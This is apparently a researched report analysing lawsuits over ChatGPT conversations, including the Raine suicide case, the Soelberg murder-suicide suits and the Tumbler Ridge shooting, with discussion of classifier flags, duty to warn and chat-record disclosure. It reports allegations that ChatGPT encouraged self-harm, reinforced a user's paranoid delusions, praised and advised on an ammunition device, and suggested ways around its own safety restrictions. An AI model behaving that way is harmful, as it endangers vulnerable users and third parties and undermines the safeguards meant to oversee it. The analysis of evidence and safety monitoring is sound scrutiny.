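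The number of messages about self-harm also has to be compared with the total number of messages. The parents' lawyers write that Adam's use rose from "a few dozen chats per day" in January to more than 300 by April, and that messages with self-harm language increased tenfold. They present this as an effect of a change in OpenAI's guidelines that February. The lawyers seem to use "chat" for a single message and its reply, since they also give a peak of more than 650 messages a day. If "a few dozen" means about 30, his total use also rose tenfold, and the proportion of messages about self-harm hardly changed. The figures may show that he was talking to ChatGPT far more, but not that his typical message had become darker.

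The flagged messages give a similar result. The lawyers report two or three a week in December and more than 20 a week by April. At 300 exchanges a day, 20 a week is about 1%. If he used ChatGPT about as much in December as in January, the proportion then was also about 1%.

One message saying that Adam planned to die that night should have been enough for an emergency response, whatever the other 99% were about. To find out how ChatGPT usually responded when he was at risk, an investigator would count the messages in which he expressed that risk and check how ChatGPT replied to each. The ratio of OpenAI's 100 referrals to the 377 flags, about a quarter, is not a reliable measure of how often he got help, because the flagged messages may include ChatGPT's own and some of the referrals may have followed messages that nobody flagged.

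The comparison between 1,275 and 213 also doesn't account for message length. ChatGPT's replies tend to be longer than a teenager's messages, so almost any word on a shared topic will appear more often in them. The warnings may also add to ChatGPT's count, since the name of the national 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline contains the word "suicide". But even if each of the 74 warnings used the word twice, they would account for 148 mentions, or about 12% of ChatGPT's total, and so explain little of the gap. The length of the replies might explain more, and a rate per thousand words would test that.

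The dates of the referrals matter because the total doesn't show whether ChatGPT's behavior changed over time. In a blog post published the day the Raines sued, and quoted by their lawyers, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long interactions. It wrote that ChatGPT might correctly point to a hotline at first but, after many messages, give an answer that breaks OpenAI's rules. A hundred referrals spread evenly over five months would suggest a fairly steady safeguard. If most came early in a conversation and the worst replies came late, the same total would support the parents' argument.

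The complaint contradicts itself on one important date. One passage places the exchange about what Adam owed his parents five days before his death, while another places it on 10 April, the day before he died. A timestamped list of every message would quickly settle which is correct.

The surrounding messages matter just as much. If ChatGPT declined to discuss hanging and gave a crisis number, that reply would add one to both the 243 mentions and the 74 warnings. A reply that gave Adam dangerous information might also add one mention, or six. A warning followed immediately by the information he wanted still counts as a warning. Researchers can code every message in a long transcript by what it does, which is slower than searching for a word but much more informative.

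### Where the classifier scores came from

According to Edelson PC, 181 of the 377 flagged messages scored above 50%, and 23 scored above 90%. More than half therefore scored 50% or lower. The firm says OpenAI's systems "documented" the scores in real time, while Adam was alive. If OpenAI has stored scores from those months, they would be strong evidence that its software detected the risk, though not that any employee knew about it.

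The complaint leaves some doubt about this. It attributes one of the scores to OpenAI's Moderation API, a safety classifier that outside developers can use, so anyone with a copy of Adam's messages could have run them through it after his death. *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself* (Arshad, 2025) reported the figure of 377 on 27 August 2025, the day after the family sued, when discovery could hardly have produced any internal logs. The figures seem more likely to have come from a run by the family's side after his death.

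In that case the scores would show that OpenAI had a tool capable of flagging the messages, which would still support an argument that the company could have done more. They would not show that the tool flagged anything at the time, because OpenAI might have used a different classifier inside ChatGPT or later changed the public one. OpenAI's logs could settle this if they record the time and classifier version for each score.

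The same evidence shows how badly a classifier can fail. Adam's last photograph, which showed his preparations, scored 0% for self-harm. The lawyers argue that OpenAI's systems had months of context by then, but a classifier that scores an image by itself can't use earlier messages. They also allege that OpenAI could have analysed whole conversations for patterns and that doing so "would have revealed" textbook warning signs, wording that suggests nobody had done this analysis.

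### Soelberg's missing conversations

First County Bank, the executor of Suzanne Adams' estate, sued OpenAI, Altman and Microsoft in San Francisco on 11 December 2025. Fortune (2025) reported the suit's central allegation, that ChatGPT intensified the "paranoid delusions" of her son, Soelberg, and helped direct them at her. According to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* (2026), the bank alleges that the chatbot convinced Soelberg he was a "warrior with divine purpose". A related suit alleges that ChatGPT told him his mother was spying on him and had tried to kill him.

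The bank's lawyers had to base the complaint largon conversations that Soelberg had posted online. The Blaze reported that OpenAI had declined to give them the full history, and that the public chats do not show him planning either death. In its first public statement on the suit, OpenAI expressed sympathy and promised to review the filings, but did not address the missing chats.

Soelberg's posts are a poor sample of his chats because he chose them himself while, by the plaintiffs' account, he was delusional. Someone who believes a chatbot has helped him uncover a conspiracy has much more reason to post replies that agree with him than one that urges him to see a doctor. The public chats may therefore make ChatGPT look more consistently agreeable than it was. They also leave out the last days, when its replies may have been far worse.

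The complete logs could show whether Soelberg mentioned a plan to hurt his mother, how ChatGPT replied, and whether its tone changed. They might also show that he hardly used ChatGPT in the final days. OpenAI can presumably check, but the estate cannot. A court can't properly infer much from the gap in the public chats, since Soelberg may have stopped posting them.

Emily Lyons, the representative of Soelberg's estate, also sued, filing in federal court about three weeks after the bank filed in state court. Law360's *Emily Lyons v. OpenAi Foundation et al* reports that OpenAI asked the judge in March 2026 to dismiss her suit because it largely mirrored the bank's. On 13 April, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause it. He reasoned that a finding about whether ChatGPT's encouragement of delusions caused Adams' death would not necessarily settle whether it caused Soelberg's suicide.

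That ruling decided whether both suits could continue, but did not order OpenAI to produce the chats. It still leaves two estates, in two courts, with a reason to ask for the same conversations. Lyons represents the man who held the account and the bank represents the woman he killed, so their legal positions are quite different.

### Why OpenAI might disclose one history and withhold another

OpenAI argued in Raine that the court needed to see the full chat history, while the estate in Adams accuses the company of withholding the full history in its case. The contrast looks bad for OpenAI, though there are some innocent explanations to test first.

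Privacy is the most obvious reason to withhold Soelberg's chats. They may contain medical details or accusations against friends and neighbours, and he can no longer consent to their release. A company should not send a person's conversations to anyone who claims that the person harmed them. OpenAI might also have an argument against disclosure under the Stored Communications Act, a federal law that limits what some online services may disclose.

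But OpenAI addressed privacy in Raine by filing the transcripts under seal, and it could offer to do the same in Adams. Courts can also order disclosure when the user is alive. In another San Francisco case, a woman sued OpenAI, alleging that her ex-boyfriend had used ChatGPT to harass her. According to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026), the judge said that the company must provide copies of the man's chats. A living user's interest in privacy is surely at least as strong as Soelberg's, especially since Soelberg had posted many of his conversations himself. Privacy is therefore a good reason to seal Soelberg's chats or remove other people's names, but a weak reason to withhold all the chats from the court.

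Estate law explains more of the difference in access to the chats. The Raines sue partly as their son's successors, and they already had his chats. The ChatGPT account in the Adams case was Soelberg's, so the bank that serves as Adams's executor has no obvious right to it. The bank needs discovery to get his messages, much as it would for his medical records.

Lyons is better placed to get the chat history. Under OpenAI's terms of use, users own what they type and what ChatGPT writes back, at least as between themselves and the company. But ownership does not guarantee a copy. Many states, including Connecticut and California, have adopted versions of a model law on dead people's digital assets, which generally lets an executor obtain the contents of private messages if the user consented, for example in a will, or if a court orders it. Lawmakers wrote these rules with email and social media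 in mind, and it is unclear how they apply to messages between a person and a chatbot.

When the bank sued in December 2025, OpenAI had apparently published no policy on deceased users' chats. A clear policy would specify who may request the chats, what proof they need, and whether the company will preserve the account while a request is pending. Without one, a family may get the full chat history if they can unlock the user's phone, but have to sue if they can't.

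The explanation that best fits both cases is what each side gains from disclosure. The Raines had already read their son's messages, so filing the transcripts revealed nothing new to them and let OpenAI cite more than 100 referrals. Releasing Soelberg's chats would give OpenAI's opponents evidence they did not have, before anyone had ordered OpenAI to do so. Most defendants would wait for an order, probably on their lawyers' advice.

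This explanation doesn't require bad faith, and outsiders can't infer from it whether the missing chats would hurt OpenAI. But it makes the company's stated concern for the full picture hard to accept as a general principle. Lyons' suit is a better test of its motives. If OpenAI gives her the complete chats under a confidentiality order, its earlier refusal may have been mainly about who was asking, but if it resists her too, estate law explains very little of that refusal.

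### The coordinated cases and the state suits

The Raine suit and the bank's are now part of a larger proceeding in California. In the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), dated 3 February, Judge Stephen M. Murphy granted a petition to coordinate lawsuits against OpenAI under the title *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, No. 5431. The order covers 12 cases filed in Los Angeles, San Francisco, San Diego and Alameda counties. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) had reported 13 cases a day earlier. The extra case may be Taylor Rose Knowlton's, which Murphy left out because he had no confirmation that the parties had received proper notice.

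Coordination makes sense for the records that all the plaintiffs want. OpenAI could produce its safety policies, test results and descriptions of its logs once instead of 12 times. The lawyers who petitioned for coordination expected discovery of "terabytes of electronically stored data" and argued that the cases involved the same version of ChatGPT. Each plaintiff's chats, memory and classifier scores would still have to be examined separately.

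The Raines and First County Bank, who share a law firm, opposed coordination, and OpenAI supported it. The order does not give the two plaintiffs' reasons, but it immediately slowed their cases. Murphy stayed all the cases until a trial judge was assigned to the whole group, and nobody could file a discovery motion during the stay. The parties still had to negotiate in good faith over incomplete answers to existing discovery requests. A plaintiff who lacked the logs could therefore ask OpenAI for them, but could not yet ask a judge to compel OpenAI to produce them.

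The order did not set a trial date or resolve any dispute over records. On 1 December 2026, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco* (2026) said the families were still learning whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible.

Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy group that represents many of the plaintiffs, announced three new suits in October and expects them to join the proceeding. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who killed himself after philosophical conversations with ChatGPT. The group says that he had no history of mental health problems and that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause. If the evidence supports this, OpenAI could not easily repeat its argument in Raine about earlier risk factors.

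Habib's father told KQED that the words "eudaimonia", a Greek term for a life well lived, and "flourishing" appeared 32 times in three sessions. The number of sessions gives the count some context, but sessions vary enormously in length, and the count does not show who introduced the words or how often ChatGPT merely repeated them. The group alleges that ChatGPT led him into these conversations unprompted, which the first few messages of each session should confirm or refute.

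On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found large identical passages in the eight complaints, which the states had coordinated and filed through the same counsel. Florida had filed a similar suit in June, so nine state courts may consider many of the same claims.

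The states mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims about the safety of its products, especially to parents. Their examples of harm include ChatGPT promoting or failing to discourage suicide and violence, encouraging delusions, and giving dangerous medical advice. They also allege that the company collected children's data without proper consent.

A state making these claims has to compare what OpenAI told the public with what the company knew, but it does not have to prove that ChatGPT caused a particular death. Internal test results, staff warnings and earlier reports of harm therefore matter more than any one transcript. The Raines could not have found those records on their son's devices, and the states will need to get them from OpenAI.

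## Tumbler Ridge: records of what the company knew before a shooting

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and younger brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. Another 27 people were hurt, according to The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026). OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier and had not told the police.

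The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs rely on chats, as the Raines do, but they also allege that OpenAI's staff recognised a danger and its leaders decided not to report it. No transcript can prove that allegation, and the evidence for it is in the company's own file on the account.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2025 | OpenAI bans Van Rootselaar's account and does not tell the police |
| After the ban | She opens a second account and keeps using ChatGPT |
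| 10 February 2026 | She kills eight people and then herself |
| April 2026 | Sam Altman apologises in a letter to the town; a week later, on 29 April, victims and families file the first seven US federal suits |
| 2 September 2026 | Lawyers announce 30 more suits, from witnesses |
| 21 September 2026 | British Columbia announces its own suit |
| Late September 2026 | The magazine *Mother Jones* publishes an account of the chats |
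| 30 October 2026 | British Columbia's privacy commissioner discloses that OpenAI is challenging an order for documents |
| 3 December 2026 | A federal judge refuses to keep the chats secret |
| 8 December 2026 | Date the judge set for their release |

### Inside the company's file

One of the April suits concerns Maya Gebala, a 12-year-old who survived with severe injuries. Her lawyers allege that OpenAI's automated system flagged the account in June 2025 for "gun violence activity and planning", according to Michigan Public (2026). They say that a safety team reviewed the content and urged management to notify the authorities, but that the company's leaders chose to deactivate the account instead.

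OpenAI has confirmed the ban, and Altman wrote that he was "deeply sorry" that the company had not alerted police. The part of the story in which staff recommended a report and leaders overruled them is still an allegation, and it matters most for establishing what the company knew.

The classifier's alert should show which messages set it off and when. The reviewers' notes should show how much they then read and whether they knew her age, her location or anything about her access to guns. A reviewer who saw only a few flagged messages might reasonably have taken them for violent fiction, whereas one who read months of chats would have had a better basis for judging.

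The next record to find is the referral threshold, the written standard for contacting police. In its 2026 account of its safety work, OpenAI described the threshold as an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. A court would need the wording that reviewers had in June 2025, which may have been different. If reviewers correctly applied a strict standard, the fault lies with whoever wrote it, but if the case met the standard and nobody called the police, the fault lies with whoever made that decision.

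OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) gives the September suits' theory of the decision in its headline. An email in which an executive worried about bad publicity would support that theory. A note attributing the decision to the user having named no target or date would suggest that OpenAI acted in good faith, although a jury could still find the standard unreasonable.

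The ban shows that OpenAI concluded she had broken its rules. It does not by itself show that the company had reason to call the police, because companies ban people for many things that would not justify a call. The ban may also have made her harder to watch, since she then wrote from another account that lacked the first one's history of worrying messages.

The plaintiffs may not get all of this file. If OpenAI's lawyers advised on whether to contact the police, the company can claim attorney-client privilege over that advice. Privilege doesn't protect the underlying facts, so it shouldn't cover the alert, the time of the review or the ban. But a company is likely to have involved a lawyer in the discussion between the safety team and the leadership.

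### The second account

The Gebala complaint also accuses OpenAI of failing to act when Van Rootselaar opened another account. Online services can link accounts through a phone number, a payment card, a device identifier or a network address. None of these is perfect. A user can easily sign up with a new email address, and a match on a home network may only mean that someone else in the household uses ChatGPT.

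To explain the failure, an investigator would compare the sign-up details of the two accounts and look for any record of an automatic check. If the accounts shared no details, OpenAI could hardly have linked them by ordinary means. If they shared a phone number and no software checked for matches, the company lacked a basic safeguard. It would be much worse if an employee saw a match and dismissed it.

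OpenAI held the records of the first account, but the model would normally have received none of them when it replied on the second account. As in Mara's case, the missing context might explain a reckless reply, but it wouldn't excuse OpenAI, because it controls what happens to a banned user's history.

The second account's messages might have been alarming enough to draw OpenAI's attention even without a link to the first account. The News International, citing *Mother Jones*, reports that ChatGPT allegedly suggested ways around its safety restrictions after the first ban. If the second account's messages triggered a classifier, OpenAI had another chance to notice her. If they didn't, the plaintiffs can ask why a system that flagged her in June missed her later.

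Most of what the public knows about the chats comes from *Mother Jones*, whose September article did not disclose its sources, according to The Canadian Press' *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats* (2026). In a second article in November, the magazine reported that ChatGPT had called an ammunition device the shooter had made "super cute" and later advised her on improving it. Readers can't tell from such extracts what came before and after them, or which account they came from, but the court's copy of the chats could show both.

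### Evidence on both sides of the border

OpenAI wants Canadian courts to hear the cases, according to MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026). It argues that the victims, police officers, mental-health providers and school officials are in British Columbia, where a California court cannot subpoena them, and that much of the evidence about causation is there too.

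That argument has some force. To show that OpenAI's silence caused the deaths, the plaintiffs have to show what would probably have happened if it had called the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) in June 2025. That depends on what officers already knew about her, whether they could have removed any guns, and how they usually handle a tip about violent messages with no date or target. OpenAI's servers hold none of that information. A call might have led only to a single visit, and the shooting might still have happened.

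The records of what OpenAI knew are presumably in California, though, along with the people who made the decision, so neither court would have easy access to all the evidence. American discovery is generally broader than Canadian discovery, so a move to Canada might leave the families with fewer internal documents.

Another reason they may get these records is that settlement talks failed. The province's premier, David Eby, accused the company of walking away from mediation and called this disgraceful, The Canadian Press reported in *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). OpenAI told reporters that it had approached the litigation with respect for the families and would continue to engage in good faith. Mediation is normally confidential, and a settlement can end a case before the records are tested at trial, as happened in the Garcia suit. By 18 September, OpenAI had filed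 dozens of motions to dismiss, as Weichel reported in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (2026).

### Judge Corley's ruling on the chats

On 3 December 2026, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley of the federal court for the Northern District of California rejected most of OpenAI's request to keep the chats under seal. The dispute was about whether the public could read them. The plaintiffs evidently had them already, since they were preparing new complaints that quoted them at length, according to *Judge Orders OpenAI to Release Tumbler Ridge Shooter's ChatGPT Logs* (Faisal, 2026).

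American courts presume that the public may see what the parties file. In the federal courts of the western states, a party that wants to seal a document closely connected to the merits must give specific, compelling reasons that outweigh that presumption. Corley found that OpenAI and Altman had not "met their burden", according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026), which sets out her answers to their arguments.

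She called a "blanket" sealing request "particularly inappropriate" because the press had already made many of the messages public. This is sensible, since a court gains little by hiding what people can read in a magazine. But it also means that anyone who leaks part of a confidential record weakens the case for keeping the rest confidential. Her other findings suggest that OpenAI would probably have lost even without the leak.

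OpenAI cited British Columbia's privacy law, but Corley found only a "vague reference" to it. The motions had been pending for more than a month, and no person or public body in the province had claimed a privacy interest. The company also pointed to the continuing RCMP investigation. Corley answered that the RCMP had not asked for sealing and that the provincial government opposed it. Publication could still harm the investigation, but the RCMP could have raised that concern themselves, and OpenAI was poorly placed to raise it for them.

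Corley did allow the plaintiffs' request to redact passages with "tactical advice and operational guidance" for making explosives or other weapons. Faisal adds that some identifying information will also stay sealed. But Corley refused the plaintiffs' request to redact possible sexual content involving a minor. Van Rootselaar had told ChatGPT that she was a minor with mental health problems, and Corley considered its responses to such a user, including to alleged requests for violent sexual fantasies, "a central issue in these cases". Redacting those passages would have hidden some of the main evidence of how the model behaved.

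The public may still not get the complete chats at once. Corley ordered that the disputed documents, except the weapons passages, be released on 8 December, the same day the plaintiffs planned to file their new complaints. Faisal reports a separate schedule for the complete logs, with seven days from the ruling to discuss redactions and 14 days to file motions on each item that a party wants sealed. As of 7 December, nothing had been released under the order. If the new complaints appear first, readers will start with passages that the plaintiffs' lawyers selected, as they did in the Raine case.

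According to press accounts, the ruling is about conversations, so it would not by itself make public the classifier alerts, the reviewers' notes or the internal debate about calling the police.

### The Stored Communications Act

OpenAI's remaining argument relied on the Stored Communications Act, which Congress passed in 1986 with email and rented computer storage in mind. The Act generally bars companies that offer such services to the public from disclosing the contents of customers' communications. A company may disclose them if the sender or recipient consents, or to the authorities if it believes in good faith that an emergency involves a danger of death or serious injury. Police can compel disclosure, usually with a warrant. But the Act has no exception for civil lawsuits, and social media companies have often used it to resist subpoenas from private parties.

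Corley found that OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT. The Act's rules for communication services cover systems that let people send and receive messages. A ChatGPT user sends messages to OpenAI's own software, so a court might treat the company as the recipient, which can consent to disclosure. The rules for storage and processing services protect contents only if the provider has no authority to access them for purposes other than storage or processing. A company whose staff read chats to enforce its rules will have difficulty meeting that condition.

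California's courts have faced a similar question about social media. In 2024, a state appeals court held that Snap and Meta fell outside the Act because they could use account contents for their own business purposes. The case then went to the California Supreme Court. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce argued in a brief, described on its page *Snap Inc. v. Superior Court of San Diego County* (2025), that the Act should protect users' messages even when a company can access them for legitimate business reasons. If ordinary safety checks removed that protection, few modern services would keep it.

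According to Faisal, Corley also found that OpenAI had not shown that the Act covered the second account. Faisal does not give Corley's reasoning. One possible explanation is that the Act defines a "user" of a communication service as someone the provider has duly authorised to use it, and a banned person who signs up again may not qualify.

The finding is narrower than some headlines suggest. OpenAI failed to prove a point in a dispute over sealing, and it could make a better argument elsewhere. Other judges do not have to follow Corley's ruling. She also did not decide that anyone who sues OpenAI may obtain a stranger's chats. That issue is closer to the one *The New York Times* raised when it sought millions of chats.

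Still, other plaintiffs will cite it. Emily Lyons, who represents Stein-Erik Soelberg's estate, is suing in the same federal district, and OpenAI would now find it harder to withhold his chats from her under the Act. Ordinary users have more reason to worry, because if the Act does not cover ChatGPT, they lose a barrier against private subpoenas, as well as the Act's rules on how police may obtain their messages. The Constitution's limits on searches would still apply to the police, but courts have not worked out in detail how those limits protect chats with an AI.

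Even if the Act applied, it probably would not have prevented OpenAI from giving a warning in June 2025. Its emergency exception allows warnings, although it refers to American government bodies. OpenAI could have told the FBI, for example, which could have contacted the RCMP.

### The privacy commissioner's demand

British Columbia's Information and Privacy Commissioner has sought records without a lawsuit for damages by ordering OpenAI to produce documents for a continuing investigation related to the shooting. OpenAI asked the province's Supreme Court for judicial review of the order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). The court would examine whether the commissioner acted reasonably and within the office's powers, not whether OpenAI handled the account properly.

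Unlike the families, a commissioner can investigate how a company handled personal information without proving that this caused a death. The commissioner may also be able to ask about the ban and the second account together, since both involve decisions about what to do with a user's data. But if the first demand for documents leads to a court case, the commissioner may wait many months for them, and records with a short retention period could be deleted in the meantime unless OpenAI preserves them. The lawsuits should help because they impose a legal hold.

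OpenAI was therefore citing British Columbia's privacy law in California to keep chats sealed while fighting the province's privacy regulator in British Columbia. The two positions can be consistent, since a company may believe both that a law protects a user's messages and that the regulator has asked for too much. But the dispute with the regulator weakens OpenAI's claim to speak for the province's interests, and the province had already told Corley that it wanted the chats released.

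### Florida State University and "could not have known"

In April 2025, two months before OpenAI banned Van Rootselaar, a gunman killed two people at Florida State University. A woman has sued OpenAI in a Florida federal court, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the shooting. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company answered that it could not have known what the gunman planned, and that it had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack.

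The first part of that defence depends on records similar to those in the Tumbler Ridge cases. If no classifier flagged the gunman's messages and no employee read them, OpenAI can fairly say that nobody there knew. Whether it should have known would still depend on what the messages contained and what a reasonable monitoring system would have caught. If OpenAI's logs contain an alert, "could not have known" becomes very hard to defend.

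OpenAI can't make the same argument so easily about Tumbler Ridge, because it banned the account. It can say that it knew about violent messages but not about a planned attack. That distinction is real, because people write violent fiction, describe intrusive thoughts and ask morbid questions about the news, and most of them never hurt anyone. But the label for the June alert, as quoted in the complaint, includes the word "planning", so the plaintiffs will want to know whether it was a broad category in the software or a reviewer's conclusion about the user.

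Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, is also conducting a criminal investigation of OpenAI and filed a civil suit against the company in June 2026, according to Rinkerman (2026) in *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts*. A criminal investigation can give prosecutors access to internal records before any civil discovery. But to convict a company, they would usually have to prove a guilty state of mind beyond reasonable doubt, which makes records of what particular employees knew even more important.

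The civil complaint shows how little evidence an outsider may have at the start. The Florida Attorney General pleads OpenAI's public statements from personal knowledge and everything else "upon information and belief", a standard phrase for allegations that a party believes but cannot yet prove. This is normal at this stage, but it means the complaint is not evidence of what happened inside OpenAI.

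### Does a flag create a duty to warn?

American law does not generally require people to protect others from a third person's crimes. The best-known exception comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). A patient told a university therapist that he intended to kill a young woman, Tatiana Tarasoff. The therapist alerted the campus police, who briefly detained the man and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff before he killed her. The California Supreme Court held that the relationship between therapist and patient can create a duty to take reasonable care to protect the person in danger.

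The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs can argue that OpenAI was in a comparable position. It invited people to confide in ChatGPT, monitored messages that nobody else could see, and employed people to decide which users were dangerous. *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting* (Moon, 2026) reports that the province is suing over the failure to notify the authorities. The duty this suit implies would require OpenAI to act on a dangerous user it had already found, but not to find every dangerous user.

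The comparison with a therapist is imperfect. A therapist examines a patient and is trained to judge whether a threat is serious, while a reviewer may have only a few minutes to read messages from a stranger in another country. *Tarasoff* also involved one identifiable victim. A false report can do harm too, since it may send armed police to the home of a distressed teenager who was writing a story.

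Some invented figures show how common false alarms could be. Suppose that 10 of a service's 10 million users are planning an attack. A classifier catches nine of them and wrongly flags one in every thousand other users, or about 10,000 people. Fewer than one in a thousand flags is correct. If human reviewers clear 99% of the false alarms and keep eight of the nine real cases, about 108 people remain, eight of whom are planning an attack. Reporting them all would mean about 12 mistaken calls to the police for every correct one.

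People disagree about whether stopping one school shooting would justify 12 mistaken calls to the police. Based on these figures, though, an automatic flag is a poor basis for a duty to call, and a careful human review is a far better one. The alleged recommendation from OpenAI's safety team therefore matters a great deal. If trained staff read the messages and concluded that the police should know, the company can't defend itself by pointing out that classifiers are generally unreliable.

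Privacy is the other main objection. In September 2026, two users proposed a class action that accuses OpenAI of misleading people about human review of their chats. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports their claim that "strangers" at outside companies read millions of conversations without consent. A broad duty to warn would require more human review. People who fear a police visit may also stop telling a chatbot about violent thoughts, including some who would have taken its advice to get help.

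A duty that depends on what a company actually knew could also encourage it to monitor chats less. A service that never reviews chats would have no alerts or notes for a plaintiff to find. To avoid this, courts could ask what a reasonable company would have monitored, although this would bring back the problem of false alarms.

Much of the disagreement is about imminence. OpenAI could cite the eight months between the ban and the shooting as evidence that no attack was imminent in June 2025. But a teenager who is planning violence may take months to get a weapon, and a standard that requires a date will not cover her until very late. In a related case, *Smith v. Jones* (1999), Canada's Supreme Court allowed a psychiatrist to reveal a man's plans despite legal privilege. It asked whether the danger was clear, serious and imminent, and accepted that a threat can be urgent even if the person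 may not act for some time. The ruling permits disclosure but does not require it. Still, its approach to timing seems better suited to a case like this one.

The News International reports that OpenAI has since promised better detection of banned users who return and procedures for referring potential threats to police. These measures address the two failures the plaintiffs allege. Whether they would have changed the outcome depends on the new wording of the threshold and on who can overrule a reviewer. Rinkerman also describes Trusted Contact, a feature from May 2026 that lets an adult nominate a friend or relative. OpenAI may notify that person after automated systems and trained reviewers find a serious risk of self-harm. The feature does not cover threats to other people, but it shows that OpenAI considers it practical to review a chat and then warn someone outside the company.

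The plaintiffs may have trouble using these changes in court. Federal evidence rules generally bar a party from using later safety improvements to prove negligence, because companies might otherwise avoid making them. The plaintiffs could still introduce the changes for another purpose, such as rebutting a claim by OpenAI that earlier referral was not feasible.

Not every claim depends on a duty to warn. Edelson PC (2026), which filed the April suits, lists aiding and abetting and product liability among its claims. A jury could decide that OpenAI had no obligation to call the RCMP and still find that ChatGPT was defective because of how it replied to the shooter. For that claim, the company's file on the ban would matter less than the context of each reply and the version of the model that wrote it.

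## The New York Times preservation order: what is deleted and what a court can keep

The most detailed public record of how OpenAI stores, deletes and hands over chats comes from a copyright case. On 27 December 2023, *The New York Times* sued OpenAI, alleging that the company had copied millions of its articles to train its models and that ChatGPT could reproduce them for users. Other publishers and authors also sued, and a federal court in New York is handling the cases together. The publishers needed ChatGPT's output logs, the records of what users typed and what ChatGPT wrote back, to find out how often it reproduces articles. The same kind of log would contain the last chats of a user who died, so the rulings and testimony are also useful to bereaved families.

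### Wang's order to stop deleting

In January 2025, the publishers asked the court to make OpenAI preserve its output logs. Magistrate Judge Ona T. Wang, who handles disputes over evidence in the case, refused to order "wholesale preservation". But she asked whether OpenAI could set aside the chats that users had asked it to delete, or anonymise them. OpenAI resisted a "carte blanche, preserve everything request", citing users' wishes and privacy laws around the world.

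By May 2025, OpenAI had still not told Judge Wang whether it would voluntarily keep chats that were due for deletion. Her *Order* of 13 May (Wang, 2025) directed the company to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted" from then on, even if a user or a privacy law required its deletion. The order could not bring back anything OpenAI had already erased.

Two days later, OpenAI asked Wang to reconsider. It argued that the deleted chats would add nothing to the tens of billions it was keeping, and that preserving them was out of proportion to the needs of the case, given users' privacy and the engineering work involved. Wang's second *Order* (2025), on 16 May, left the first in place. She returned to a hypothetical from January, in which a user gets around the *Times*' paywall, hears about the lawsuit, and asks OpenAI to delete everything. If many users did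 this, the deleted chats would contain more of what the publishers were looking for than the surviving ones.

As a hypothetical example, suppose users delete 100,000 of a million chats, and ChatGPT reproduced an article in 1% of the deleted chats but only 0.1% of the rest. The true total is 1,900 chats, but someone who sampled only the surviving chats and applied their rate to all million would estimate about 1,000.

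District Judge Sidney Stein, who oversees the case, upheld the order on 26 June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he called it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they were using ChatGPT to infringe copyright. Families face a similar problem, because a teenager may well delete the chats he least wants his parents to find. The chats left in his account may therefore look calmer than his conversations as a whole.

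OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) says the order did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise or ChatGPT Edu, the versions for large organisations and universities. It also did not affect business customers with a "zero data retention" agreement, because OpenAI never stores their messages.

OpenAI's duty to keep new data ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement that Wang approved on 9 October. Maatman, Donoho and Ryan summarise the terms in *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*. OpenAI had to keep the logs it had already set aside, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to preserve data from accounts that the agreement identified by domain.

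OpenAI therefore still has some users' data from April to September 2025 in separate storage. It says only a small, audited legal and security team can open it, and only to meet legal obligations. Nobody has reported that Stein-Erik Soelberg, who died in August 2025, deleted any chats. If he did so that summer, copies may still exist, and the lawyers for both estates should ask about them. A chat that Adam Raine deleted on the day he died, 11 April, would have been due for erasure by 11 May, two days before Wang's order.

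### Twenty million chats, then 88 million more

Preserving the logs did not give the publishers access to them. According to OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025), the *Times* originally demanded 1.4 billion chats, and in July 2025 the publishers asked for 120 million. OpenAI offered a random sample of 20 million from December 2022 to November 2024, with personal information removed. The publishers accepted this but reserved the right to ask for more.

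According to Data Privacy and Security Insider, OpenAI changed its position in October. It now wanted to search the 20 million chats itself and hand over only those that involved the publishers' work. On 7 November, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million, and Stein affirmed her decision on 5 January 2026.

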